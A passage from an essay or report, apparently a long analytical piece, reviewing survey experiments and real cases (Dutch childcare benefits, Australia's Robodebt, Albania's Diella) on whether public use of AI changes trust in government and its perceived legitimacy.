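Respondents rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale when AI proposed the sites. AI involvement made no detectable difference to how fair they thought the process was, whether they expected it to achieve its goals, or whether they accepted the decision. This looks very similar to the result for the EU budget, from a larger and more representative sample.

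However, the gap in influence may have little to do with AI. A citizens' council gives residents an unusually direct say, and most German planning decisions do not involve one. Lünich and colleagues point out that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared AI with ordinary planning by officials. The experiment also had no version in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the officials' approval mattered.

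To test whether people accept AI more readily in an emergency, half of the respondents also read a statement by Germany's economics minister that described energy as a weapon. They showed no sign of accepting AI more readily than the other respondents. This is weak evidence about emergencies in general, because Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and those who hadn't read the statement were probably already worried about energy.

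People's attitudes to wind power were a far better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than who had proposed the sites (standardised coefficients of 0.63 and 0.02). Someone who opposes a turbine near her house is therefore unlikely to care much whether a computer or a council suggested it. In the Swedish experiments on begging and religious symbols, getting the preferred decision likewise mattered much more than the procedure.

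Both German experiments suggest that people will accept a good deal of AI in politics if politicians or officials make the final decisions. Lünich and colleagues cite Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) for the related view that concerns about technocracy emerge when AI seems to displace elected officials. A government could therefore rely heavily on AI without losing much perceived legitimacy, as long as people still believe that someone they elected can reject its advice.

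### Permits and other administrative decisions

Processing permits is closer to the benefits office's work, because in both, officials apply rules to individual cases. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint survey experiment with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Respondents repeatedly chose between two options whose features varied randomly and independently, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

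The options were AI systems for processing work visas or residents' parking permits. Some respondents considered a parking policy based on where people lived, which left officials little discretion. Others considered one based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change to a system affected the chance that people would choose it.

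| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy mattered much more than human involvement. For visa decisions, a fully automated system with 99% accuracy would be roughly 14 points more popular than one with 80% accuracy that left three-quarters of the decision to officials. Adding officials also didn't make people noticeably more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm.

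There was weak evidence that people wanted officials to make most of the decision for the first parking policy, and no evidence of this for the second. When officials had a lot of discretion, people seemed to prefer that they make only 25% of the decision, although the evidence for this was also weak. One possible reason is that people do not trust officials to judge their neighbours' needs impartially.

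Losing the right to appeal bothered people more than losing human involvement in the first decision. That makes sense if they want humans involved mainly to correct mistakes. In the benefits office, people might therefore find a fully automated first decision with a proper appeal more acceptable than a system in which an officer approves every assessment but nobody can challenge a refusal.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that people care about how well a public AI system performs. But every option included AI, and respondents saw accuracy rates for the AI but not for officials. Choosing 99% accuracy over 80% therefore shows how much respondents value accuracy once a government has decided to use AI. It doesn't show whether they would take decisions away from officials who got 12% of them wrong.

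Acceptance also depends on what an official decision does to people. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* describes experiments in a national American survey. Respondents were more willing to accept algorithms in decisions meant to help people than in decisions meant to punish them, and more willing to accept algorithms that drew conclusions about groups than about individuals. Whether a decision helps or punishes people is separate from whether AI assists or replaces officials. An AI system could decide who gets food aid without any official, or only advise a judge on a prison sentence.

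By this account, people would be fairly comfortable with AI deciding where to put street lights and would object most to AI deciding parole. Disability claims fall somewhere in between, since the office that handles them exists to help people but has to judge each claimant individually. This limits how much good results can increase acceptance of AI. People are least willing to let AI decide when individuals are being punished, which policing and criminal justice involve, yet violent crime is where a government seemed to have most to lose if machines outperformed it.

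### Choosing an algorithm and liking its decisions

Respondents in these surveys rated imaginary systems, but Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by Robots*, let people choose whether a human or an algorithm would divide up money they had earned. The 212 participants, almost all students, came from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers. They earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence test puzzle, so that luck, effort and talent each contributed. The researchers then paired the participants, showed them both partners' earnings, and asked who should redistribute the tokens between them.

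The human decision-maker was another participant, who had no stake in the outcome and was asked to "make a fair decision". The algorithm used a survey of what 506 people in Britain and Germany considered fair. Participants knew that the algorithm was based on such a survey, but nobody told them that it made better decisions. There was no agreed measure of "better", because people disagree about whether someone who wins money in a coin toss deserves to keep it.

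Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time. The researchers suspected that people wanted to avoid a biased human, so for some pairs they revealed which of two paintings the participant and the human decision-maker each preferred. In earlier research, even a similarity this trivial had led people to favour their own group. But when participants had this information, they chose the algorithm 64% of the time, whether the information seemed likely to help or hurt them, so this potential source of bias does not explain their preference.

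Once participants saw the results, they were slightly more satisfied with the human decisions and thought them slightly fairer, even after the researchers accounted for how the money was divided. Chugunova and Luhan also found that people strongly disliked decisions that did not fit any recognisable principle of fairness, which made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'.

The algorithm produced more of these decisions because, for each type of token, it copied a survey answer at random, in proportion to how many people had given it. When one participant had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of people in the survey had left the tokens alone and 22% had split them equally, so the algorithm had the same chances of doing each. It then made separate random choices for luck and talent. It could therefore split what people had worked for but let the winner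 of the coin toss keep everything, which few people would defend.

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), where Chugunova works, concluded in an early account of the research that an algorithm must apply fairness principles consistently to meet people's expectations. The same could hold in a benefits office, where claimants might welcome an AI system because they expect it to be impartial, then object when it treats two similar claims differently for no reason they can see.

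The experiment also shows that polls asking people to choose between a human and a machine can mislead, because someone can prefer the machine beforehand and like its decisions less afterwards. Authority depends on people continuing to accept it after actual decisions, including unwelcome ones. But neither decision-maker in Hamburg had a legal or democratic mandate, so participants could choose the algorithm without taking power from anyone entitled to it, whereas voters who replaced an elected council with an algorithm would be giving up much more.

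### Who would decide otherwise

Some people may want AI to decide because they dislike the person who would otherwise decide. For *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 Americans in summer 2024 whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully describe Powell as the appointee of a president from either party.

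Support for handing the decision to AI was higher when people read that a president from the other party, rather than their own, had appointed Powell. Among people whose belief about Powell's party changed because of what they read, support increased by over 45%. The average effect across everyone who read the message would be smaller. In a hypothetical example, if a message changed the beliefs of one in five readers and raised support by 45 points among only those readers, average support would rise by 9 points.

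The AI was equally good at setting interest rates in both versions, but people saw the human it would replace differently. Many Americans could therefore turn to AI because they think it doesn't belong to the other party, even if they don't believe it performs better. If so, the preference might not last. Republicans who want AI to set interest rates under a Democratic appointee may want a human again once a Republican appoints the next one. That would look more like specific support for the people in charge than a lasting change in who people think has the right to decide.

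This kind of support would also disappear if people thought that the other party controlled the AI system.

In *Either I win or nobody wins*, Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo surveyed 3,000 people in Spain in July 2023 for an experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents help choose which public projects to fund. Respondents picked up to three proposals within a budget of €23 million. They then learned which proposals had won, and half found that their own choices had lost.

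The researchers also varied the procedure across four groups of respondents. The first group took part in an ordinary vote, and the second in a vote in which they could see the arguments. For the third, a transparent AI system took everyone's votes into account and chose the best option. For the fourth, an opaque AI system chose the best option. None of the four descriptions included evidence that AI chose better projects.

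Getting their preferred projects had by far the largest effect on people's satisfaction. The procedure mattered mainly to those who had not got what they wanted, and they were more satisfied when the opaque AI system had decided than when either vote or the transparent system had.

This seems to contradict the EU budget experiment, in which AI alone did worst, and the usual advice to make public algorithms transparent. One explanation, suggested by the paper's title, is that people who lose a vote have been beaten by their neighbours, which does not happen when a machine chooses the projects on other grounds. Losers may also have assumed that the opaque system had information they lacked. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the two AI systems differed both in how open they were and in whether they used people's votes.

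The Spanish result is also in some tension with the American experiment in which people who lost a vote trusted the outcome more after learning about those on the other side. But participants in that experiment learned about one another's lives and reasons, which a vote count does not reveal. The Spanish respondents were also only rating their satisfaction with an imaginary budget. They might have felt differently if an opaque system had cancelled a real playground in their neighbourhood and they could get no explanation.

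### What people think democracy is for

*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics* (König, 2022) surveyed 1,115 German adults aged 18 to 74 to examine whether support for AI depends on the kind of democracy people want. Unlike the experiments above, the survey shows which attitudes go together but not what causes them. Respondents read that AI already helps or replaces professionals in some other fields, but received no evidence that it governs better than people do.

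Respondents rated six uses of AI, from routine office work to making decisions in place of politicians and running for office. Support fell as the AI's authority grew. Only routine administrative work scored above the midpoint of the scale, and AI that helped ministries or members of parliament scored below it. Support was very low for AI that replaced politicians, although about one respondent in ten rated this neutral or better.

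General optimism about AI was the main predictor of support for using it in administration or to assist politicians, and people's ideas about democracy hardly mattered. For AI that replaced politicians, optimism mattered less than half as much, and ideas about democracy became important.

People were less willing to let AI replace politicians if they valued competing views and the chance to keep challenging decisions, or if they wanted politics to carry out a single will of the people. Support was higher among those who wanted politicians simply to follow public opinion, and among those happy to leave politics to professionals and not think about it. König describes supporters as people who accept whatever works if it gives citizens what they want.

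People who wanted experts to govern were no more likely to want AI to replace politicians. They probably had human experts in mind. So the surveys in which large majorities of Poles and Romanians approved of decisions by unelected experts should not count as evidence of support for government by AI.

The survey also counts against one version of step 5, in which people who lose faith in politicians turn to machines. People who were less satisfied with democracy were only slightly more favourable to AI that replaced politicians, and general discontent with politicians made no clear difference. This is compatible with the experiment about Powell, which concerned a particular official with a connection to the opposing party, while König asked about politics in general. A voter could want a machine to take power from her opponents and still think her own party should govern.

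### Working under an algorithm and reading about AI

Most people in these studies had little experience of AI making decisions about them. More experience might make them more willing to let it govern, or less willing if it treated them badly. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this on more than 1,500 American workers.

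The researchers hired the workers on an online job platform in February 2023. They first asked the workers how they felt about algorithms replacing humans in public decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps. A few days later, the workers learned whether they had been given a task that paid $3 or a less attractive one that paid $1. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a named staff member had. In reality, the assignment was random and everyone did the same work.

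The job was to read eight comments by experts and rate how positive they were. Some workers read mostly about the benefits of AI, such as greater accuracy, others read mostly about its risks, such as racial discrimination, and the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers took a second survey about public decisions. It appeared to come from a different employer, so that they would be less likely to connect it to the first.

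Having an algorithm as a boss did not detectably change people's views on AI in government, whether it had given them the better job or refused it. Workers did notice the algorithm, as those it assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort than those assigned by a member of staff. Some of those who missed out on the better job complained that an algorithm could not know what they were capable of, while others made much the same complaint about the member of staff.

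Workers who read mostly about AI's benefits became more supportive of using it in government, including those who had been sceptical beforehand. The average effect was small, at about 0.04 on the researchers' combined scale, but some answers changed more. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI in parole and restraining order decisions hardly changed.

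When the researchers asked which comment was most convincing, 26% of those who had read about benefits mentioned AI's accuracy. Only 7% mentioned a comment that emotional or tired humans make inconsistent judgements, and 6% one that mood sways humans. In the question-order experiment, by contrast, merely thinking about AI made human recruiters look worse. People who want the public to accept AI may do better to show that it is accurate than to complain about officials.

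### What "visibly better" has to mean

Step 2 requires AI systems to be visibly better than officials. The experiment with the workers suggests that people who deal with an AI that treats them well may change their views very little, and that people are more likely to change their minds about AI in government because of something they read.

There is also a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a claimant thinks it equally likely that the benefits office gets 12% of claims wrong, as its staff did, or 4%, as the AI system did. She then gets a decision that she knows is correct. A correct decision is only slightly more likely at the lower error rate (96% against 88%), so the probability she gives to that rate should rise only from 50% to about 52%. Ten correct decisions in a row would raise it to only about 70%. Most claimants never get ten decisions, and someone whose claim fails often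 cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

An auditor who checks 10,000 claims can easily see the difference, but for most people better performance becomes visible when somebody measures it, publishes the result and is believed. This gives governments, journalists and companies a good deal of influence over step 2. A ministry that never publishes its error rates may avoid an unfavourable comparison for years while AI handles thousands of claims successfully. A widely reported scandal could also outweigh many good decisions that nobody counted.

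The workers' experiment does not show that people ignore personal experience entirely. The workers had one brief encounter with an algorithm that handed out jobs, which may not have seemed relevant to parole or food stamps. An AI system's decision on a disability claim would matter more to people and be more obviously connected to government. The workers also did not find out whether the algorithm had chosen well.

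The workers read experts' general opinions and predictions about AI, which the researchers had taken from a 2018 survey, although King's College London describes this information as factual and objective. None of the comments compared an AI system with officials doing the same job. In early 2023, only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans had similar views on AI in government. People who have since made up their minds, or who follow their party's position, may be harder to persuade.

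### The experiment that is missing

People in these studies were most willing to accept AI for applying rules, where its advantage over officials is also easiest to show, and least willing to accept it for making political choices. People can accept AI for rule-based work without rejecting the office that uses it. A claimant, for example, may be glad that the office uses an accurate system and still think the office has the right to decide her claim.

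Resistance to AI in politics could be weaker than it looks. Most of the evidence comes from surveys between 2019 and 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now and many respondents had hardly used it. In the EU budget experiment, people thought AI alone would be worse at achieving the budget's goals. Good evidence that it was better might change their minds if that was why they rejected it, but would make little difference if they thought only people they had elected should divide up public money.

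These studies cannot separate the two, because none of them showed people real evidence that AI had outperformed officials and then asked about the right to decide. Participants in the EU budget study read only a promise of good results. Horvath and colleagues gave accuracy rates for AI but not for officials. Bansak and Paulson gave figures for both, but asked people which they would choose.

A better experiment could use a real audit like the one in the benefits example. All three groups would learn that the staff had an error rate of 12%. The second group would also learn that an AI system got 4% of the same claims wrong, and the third would learn that a human-run office in another region got 4% of similar claims wrong. The researchers would then ask how satisfied people were with the staff, whether the office had the right to decide claims, and whether they would accept a refusal from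 it. The third group is needed because any unfavourable comparison might make people think less of the office. If belief in the office's right to decide fell further in the second group than in the third, being outperformed by a machine would be more damaging than being outperformed by other people.

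## What happens to trust when the government itself uses AI

In the audit, the AI system competed with the benefits office, but a minister who saw the figures could adopt the system. The office's error rate would then be 4%, and she could take credit for the improvement.

In the earlier model, satisfaction with a government that scored 60 was 47.5 when people compared it with an AI system that scored 85. If the government handed all its work to that system and people gave it full credit, its score and satisfaction would both be 85. If people credited it with only half of the improvement, its score would be 72.5, and satisfaction would be 72.5 + 0.5 × (72.5 − 85), or about 66. In both cases, satisfaction is higher than if the government competes with the system. But the model covers only performance, and people may also care how a government gets its results.

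### More trust and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in the United Kingdom. They recruited people from an online panel, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each respondent read three short texts about how their country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions.

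The researchers randomly varied who did the work in each text. In one version, officials or judges did it by hand, with delays or inconsistent decisions. In another, an AI system processed the tax returns and welfare applications and scored the risk each defendant posed. This version mentioned only benefits, such as welfare decisions that took days instead of weeks.

The other three versions listed the same benefits, but each added a problem. In the dependency version, people had lost the skill to check the system or do without it. In the contestability version, hardly anyone could get a human to reconsider a decision. In the opacity version, nobody knew how the system reached its decisions, and its developer refused to explain.

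After each text, respondents rated their trust in the government and their feeling that people were losing control over its decisions, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Text | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and no practical way to appeal | 2.76 | 5.36 |
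| AI, benefits and opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading only about AI's benefits raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. The gain in trust was largest for welfare, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail. This fits the American finding that people accept algorithms more readily in decisions meant to help people than in those meant to punish them.

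Adding any of the three problems pushed trust below its level for the human-run service, even though respondents had just read about the benefits, but for welfare only opacity clearly did so. The welfare declines for dependency (0.24 points) and for the lack of an appeal (0.20) could be due to chance. Respondents still felt much less in control of welfare decisions after reading about each problem, so they may have been willing to give up some control to avoid the long waits in the human-run service.

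Wuttke and colleagues also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. After the human version, 45% of respondents wanted more. After the version with benefits alone, 23% did, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the AI it described had largely met the demand. After the versions with problems, between 66% and 70% wanted less.

The working paper gives the same figure, 45.4%, for the share of people who felt a lack of control after reading the human version. This is probably a mistake. The figure seems to belong to the question about wanting more AI, since the paper's statistical models imply that about 44% wanted more. The averages in the table do not depend on this figure.

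### What the texts may have measured

One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". For tax and welfare, the human versions described long delays and the AI versions described fast service, so respondents may have been rewarding speed. A human-run office that answered within a day might have gained just as much trust, but none of the texts described one.

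The versions with problems also went well beyond describing possible risks. Respondents read that errors had affected self-employed people and that nobody had the expertise to find the cause, or that critics had accused the system of treating minorities unfairly. One of the tax texts said that an "anonymous machine" made the most important decisions. Respondents then rated whether "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions that affected their lives, so some may just have been repeating what they had read.

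Human-run offices can also lose their experienced staff, refuse to give reasons and make appeals hopeless. The experiment did not include a text about such an office, so it cannot show whether people objected to AI or to unaccountable administration.

These objections matter less for the version that described only benefits, which still lowered people's sense of control by 0.36 points. In an earlier test with 301 other people, that version raised average agreement that the government could not function without AI from 3.27 to 4.08. People seem to have worked out for themselves that a government that uses AI might come to depend on it.

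The experiment did not measure whether respondents thought the government had the right to make these decisions. A respondent who feels that people have lost control of the government is close to doubting its input legitimacy, but could still accept a tax bill as binding. The results therefore suggest that a government can gain trust by using AI while weakening one of the grounds for its legitimacy, but they do not show that fewer people accepted its authority.

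### Whether success leads to failure

Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI for routine work, the service improves, and trust rises. Encouraged, the government uses AI more widely and employs fewer people who could do the work themselves. As AI spreads, the public learns that the government cannot easily check it, reverse its decisions or stop using it. People feel they have lost control, and trust falls. The early success contributes to this fall, because the government would have stopped using a system that worked badly from the start.

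The experiment gives a rough estimate of how many people would have to hear about a problem before trust fell below the level for human-run services. Trust averaged 3.71 among people who read only about the benefits of AI and about 2.71 among those who also read about one of the problems. If everyone heard about the benefits, average trust would fall below the human-run level of 3.21 once more than about half the public had also heard about a problem. The same calculation gives about 41% for tax, 43% for bail and 70% for welfare, so a problem could become more widely known at a benefits office than at a tax office or a court before trust fell below that level.

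But this assumes that learning about a problem over several years has the same effect as reading a paragraph about it. Each respondent saw the texts within a few minutes, so the study did not track anyone whose trust rose over years of good service and then collapsed. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they used the texts as an approximation because they could not survey people in the future.

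The approximation could be wrong in either direction. Someone whose payments had arrived correctly for five years might dismiss a warning about dependency. But she might react more strongly than the respondents did if the system had just stopped her payments and she could find nobody to correct it. The texts also presented the damage as already done, whereas governments can act before the problems become serious, for example by keeping enough assessors to hear appeals.

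The public might also never find out. Niu (2026) argues that AI support for decisions can make failures harder for the public to see and challenge, even if it doesn't change how likely they are. Drawing on the history of imperial China, Niu describes a gradual loss of sovereignty in which formal authority stays where it was while the real capacity to govern moves elsewhere. A benefits office could lose control of its decisions in this way while surveys showed record trust.

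A better test would follow the same people while a government introduced AI in some regions several years before others. If the failure-by-success theory is right, trust should first rise in the early regions and then fall below its level in the regions that waited. If trust stayed high, researchers would need to check whether the offices could still overrule and replace their AI systems. The theory would be wrong about offices that could, while Niu's worry would look more accurate for those that could not.

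### How far one failure spreads

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung report 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on how people react to mistakes by government AI. People who learned that one public algorithm had failed expected other algorithms to fail too. When a human official had made the mistake, people drew weaker conclusions about other officials.

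The researchers traced this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. The public can blame a miscalculated payment on one clerk's carelessness, but the same mistake by an algorithm seems to be the fault of algorithms in general. An accurate system in the benefits office could therefore lose public confidence because the tax authority bought a bad one.

This reaction is sometimes reasonable. If two departments build their systems on the same company's model, both systems may well share its weaknesses. A single system can also repeat the same mistake in every similar claim, whereas forty clerks would each make different ones. But a simple formula for calculating benefits and a machine-learning model for predicting crime have little in common, so the failure of one is little evidence that the other will fail.

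In the model of satisfaction, a public failure by a rival AI system made human officials look better. If the government has already adopted AI, the failure is its own, so its officials do not benefit.

### Who gets the blame

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held a public organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human.

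They did hold it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside firm had. This gives governments an incentive to buy systems rather than build them, because an office will take less of the blame if a system it bought discriminates. But the office may understand that system less, and it can usually inspect and correct its own systems more easily.

This evidence suggests that a government would avoid little blame by delegating unpopular decisions to an algorithm, although delegating them to an outside contractor may work. The result may be less certain in other countries, because the Dutch respondents had recently lived through a national scandal over this kind of discrimination.

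### The Dutch and Australian scandals

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over minor paperwork errors. From 2013, it used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

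Officials used the model to help decide whom to investigate, but they demanded the money themselves, under a harsh reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld for years. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simpler method than a risk model. From 2015, the government compared the earnings reported by people on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Because people reported their income every two weeks, the scheme divided the annual figure into equal two-week amounts.

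Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she correctly reported earning nothing, and could bill her for benefits she was entitled to. She would then have to prove the bill wrong, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

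The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way. It conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, and agreed in 2020 to repay the money. In 2023, a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

It is harder to say what either scandal did to trust. Trust in the Dutch government fell during 2021, but the country was also under pandemic restrictions and in its longest negotiations to form a government. Trust in Australia's federal government rose sharply in 2020, the year it agreed to repay the debts, but the rise was almost certainly due to the pandemic. Robodebt's victims made up only about 2% of Australian adults, so even if all of them had stopped trusting the government, an ordinary opinion poll could easily miss the change.

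Elections don't show a simple reaction either. The Dutch prime minister's party came first in the March 2021 election, two months after his government had resigned over the scandal. The Australian coalition that introduced Robodebt won in 2019, after years of criticism of the scheme, and lost in 2022. Voters had many other things to consider, but neither scandal seems to have caused a collapse in support for the political system. Courts, journalists and members of parliament helped expose both schemes, which may have given people some reason to keep faith in their institutions.

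Both cases support Wuttke and colleagues' emphasis on being able to understand and challenge a decision. Dutch parents often could not find out what they had done wrong, and Australians had to disprove a calculation that the government had no right to rely on. But they are poor examples of failure by success, because neither scheme first won people over by providing better service. Régis and Martin-Bariteau argue in *Governing with AI* that the results of AI in government depend more on the institution's capacity and accountability than on how sophisticated the technology is. In both countries, a more accurate system would have helped, and so would officials who took complaints seriously.

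### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has made a more ambitious promise about AI. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that his new cabinet would include Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an actor. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella's main job would be to assess every bid for a public contract independently. GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* reported that it would eventually handle all the government's procurement decisions. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports Rama's promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

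Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. In a video message to parliament, the avatar asked lawmakers to judge it by its function and not its origin. This appealed to output legitimacy, but Diella had not yet assessed any bids that lawmakers could judge it by.

The system was also never independent of the government. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so at least a human would have to answer for it. The decree did not list Diella as a minister, and the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that under Albania's constitution a minister has to be a physical person who is accountable to citizens.

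But it also meant that people who distrusted Rama had little reason to trust Diella. Opposition lawmakers, some of whom disputed the result of that year's election, protested so loudly that the debate on the government's programme ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike the Americans who may have seen AI as a neutral replacement for the Federal Reserve's chair, Albania's opposition faced a system that the prime minister controlled.

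Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella. In December 2025, a court placed senior officials at the agency under house arrest during an investigation into alleged corruption (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). Prosecutors suspect them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

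The allegations weaken the reason for trusting Diella, although they do not show that it is biased or that anyone has tampered with it. Bribes can still tempt the people who choose its data, write its instructions and decide which bids reach it, even though they cannot tempt a machine. The media scholar Mark Marku made a similar point to Shehu, arguing that allegations against the agency inevitably affect the credibility of a system meant to remove human corruption.

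The government has since described Diella's role more cautiously, though not consistently. 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (10 November 2026) reported that Rama told a forum in Paris he wanted public procurement to run entirely on AI. A week later, he presented a new procurement model in Albania. The government's account of it, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that technology will support every stage of the process but humans will still make the decisions.

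Diella is still supposed to oversee the technical requirements for contracts, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids, so humans may make the decisions only formally. But Rama said that the government was only now ready to start building the new system. More than a year after the announcement, Diella therefore provides no evidence of how people react when AI allocates public contracts well or badly.

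It does show a risk in how governments promote AI. By advertising a machine as incorruptible, Rama invited Albanians to think of their human officials as corrupt. Yet in the same November speech, he praised those officials for cutting the share of procurement procedures negotiated directly, without competition, from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the year before the speech. If those figures are right, most of the improvement came before Diella existed.

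Rama also complained that one failed hospital operation becomes a national scandal while 60,000 successful ones go unreported. Public contracts would get the same coverage, and his promise that they would be "100% incorruptible" makes the problem worse, because a single rigged tender would disprove it. An office that promised to cut its errors from 12% to 4% could survive a few embarrassing cases.

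## Who would gain the authority that governments lost

Step 5 is the prediction that if people stop believing a government has the right to decide, they will come to believe that AI systems, or whoever runs them, have that right. One widely quoted set of polls seems to show that this is already happening. During 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tries to give the public more say over AI, surveyed about 1,000 people at a time in some 70 countries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

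### What the polls found

Tech and Social Cohesion's newsletter article on the fourth survey, *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, reports the figure differently. It says 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The 58% would then be the share who trust chatbots, not the share who trust them more than politicians.

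The newsletter is almost certainly right. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes questions about how far people trust chatbots, not about which of two options they trust more. The project's other figures for trust in chatbots are in the same range. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, reported that 56.6% trusted them and 15.5% distrusted them, and the project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* put trust at 50% across three surveys.

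If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, then at least 30% trust chatbots but not officials. The share who trust chatbots more than officials could be well above 30%, because some people who distrust both will distrust officials more. But the published figures do not show that this share is 58%.

The project also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, and 37% agreed. The figure has hardly changed between surveys (38% in August 2025 and 36.6% in the project's ninth survey), although AI systems improved a great deal over this period. If better AI performance steadily led more people to hold this belief, the figure should have risen.

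A much smaller number comes from the ninth survey, in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI system deciding on their behalf, 8.4% chose a human deciding on their behalf, and almost half (49.7%) chose an AI system that would help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reported the 3.7% as the share of people willing to let AI make the actual choice, but some who preferred another option may also have been willing.

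The 3.7% therefore leaves out anyone who would accept a decision by AI but would rather make it personally. It is also weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than it seems, since people were almost as unwilling to let another human decide. They may have been imagining a neighbourhood meeting, where they could realistically decide for themselves. Few people expect to set interest rates or assess disability claims themselves, so for those tasks the choice is between a human and a machine.

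### Trusting advice and accepting an order

The same people can give such different answers because the questions measure different things.

| Question | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust your chatbot to act in your best interests? | 58% do | Trust in an adviser |
| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your representatives? | 37% agree | Opinion of its ability |
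| How would you most like community decisions to be handled? | 3.7% choose AI deciding for them | Preferred decision-maker |
| If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% say never | Right to rule |

A woman might trust her accountant's advice, think he would write a better tax code than parliament, and even vote for him if he stood for election. But she would not owe a new tax just because he announced one.

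Trust in a chatbot is especially hard to turn into authority, because a chatbot usually serves one person at a time. Two neighbours arguing over a fence could each describe the dispute to a chatbot, get sympathetic advice, and come to believe that it acts in their best interests, whereas a court would have to disappoint one of them. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) similarly called the comparison between chatbots and elected officials "apples-to-oranges".

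Of these questions, the one about rules comes closest to testing the whole argument, because it asked people to assume that AI was more accurate. About two-thirds still said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. One of the most popular explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, an objection that better performance would not answer.

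But a third of participants did not say "never", which is a large minority on a question about who makes the law. Some of them may have wanted AI to decide only in emergencies, or only with parliament's approval. Participants were also imagining a more accurate system, and might react differently to one that had outperformed their own government for years.

### Who answered

The index describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe. In its account of the ninth survey, however, the Collective Intelligence Project said the poll was not nationally representative. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research studies, and 67% of them were under 35.

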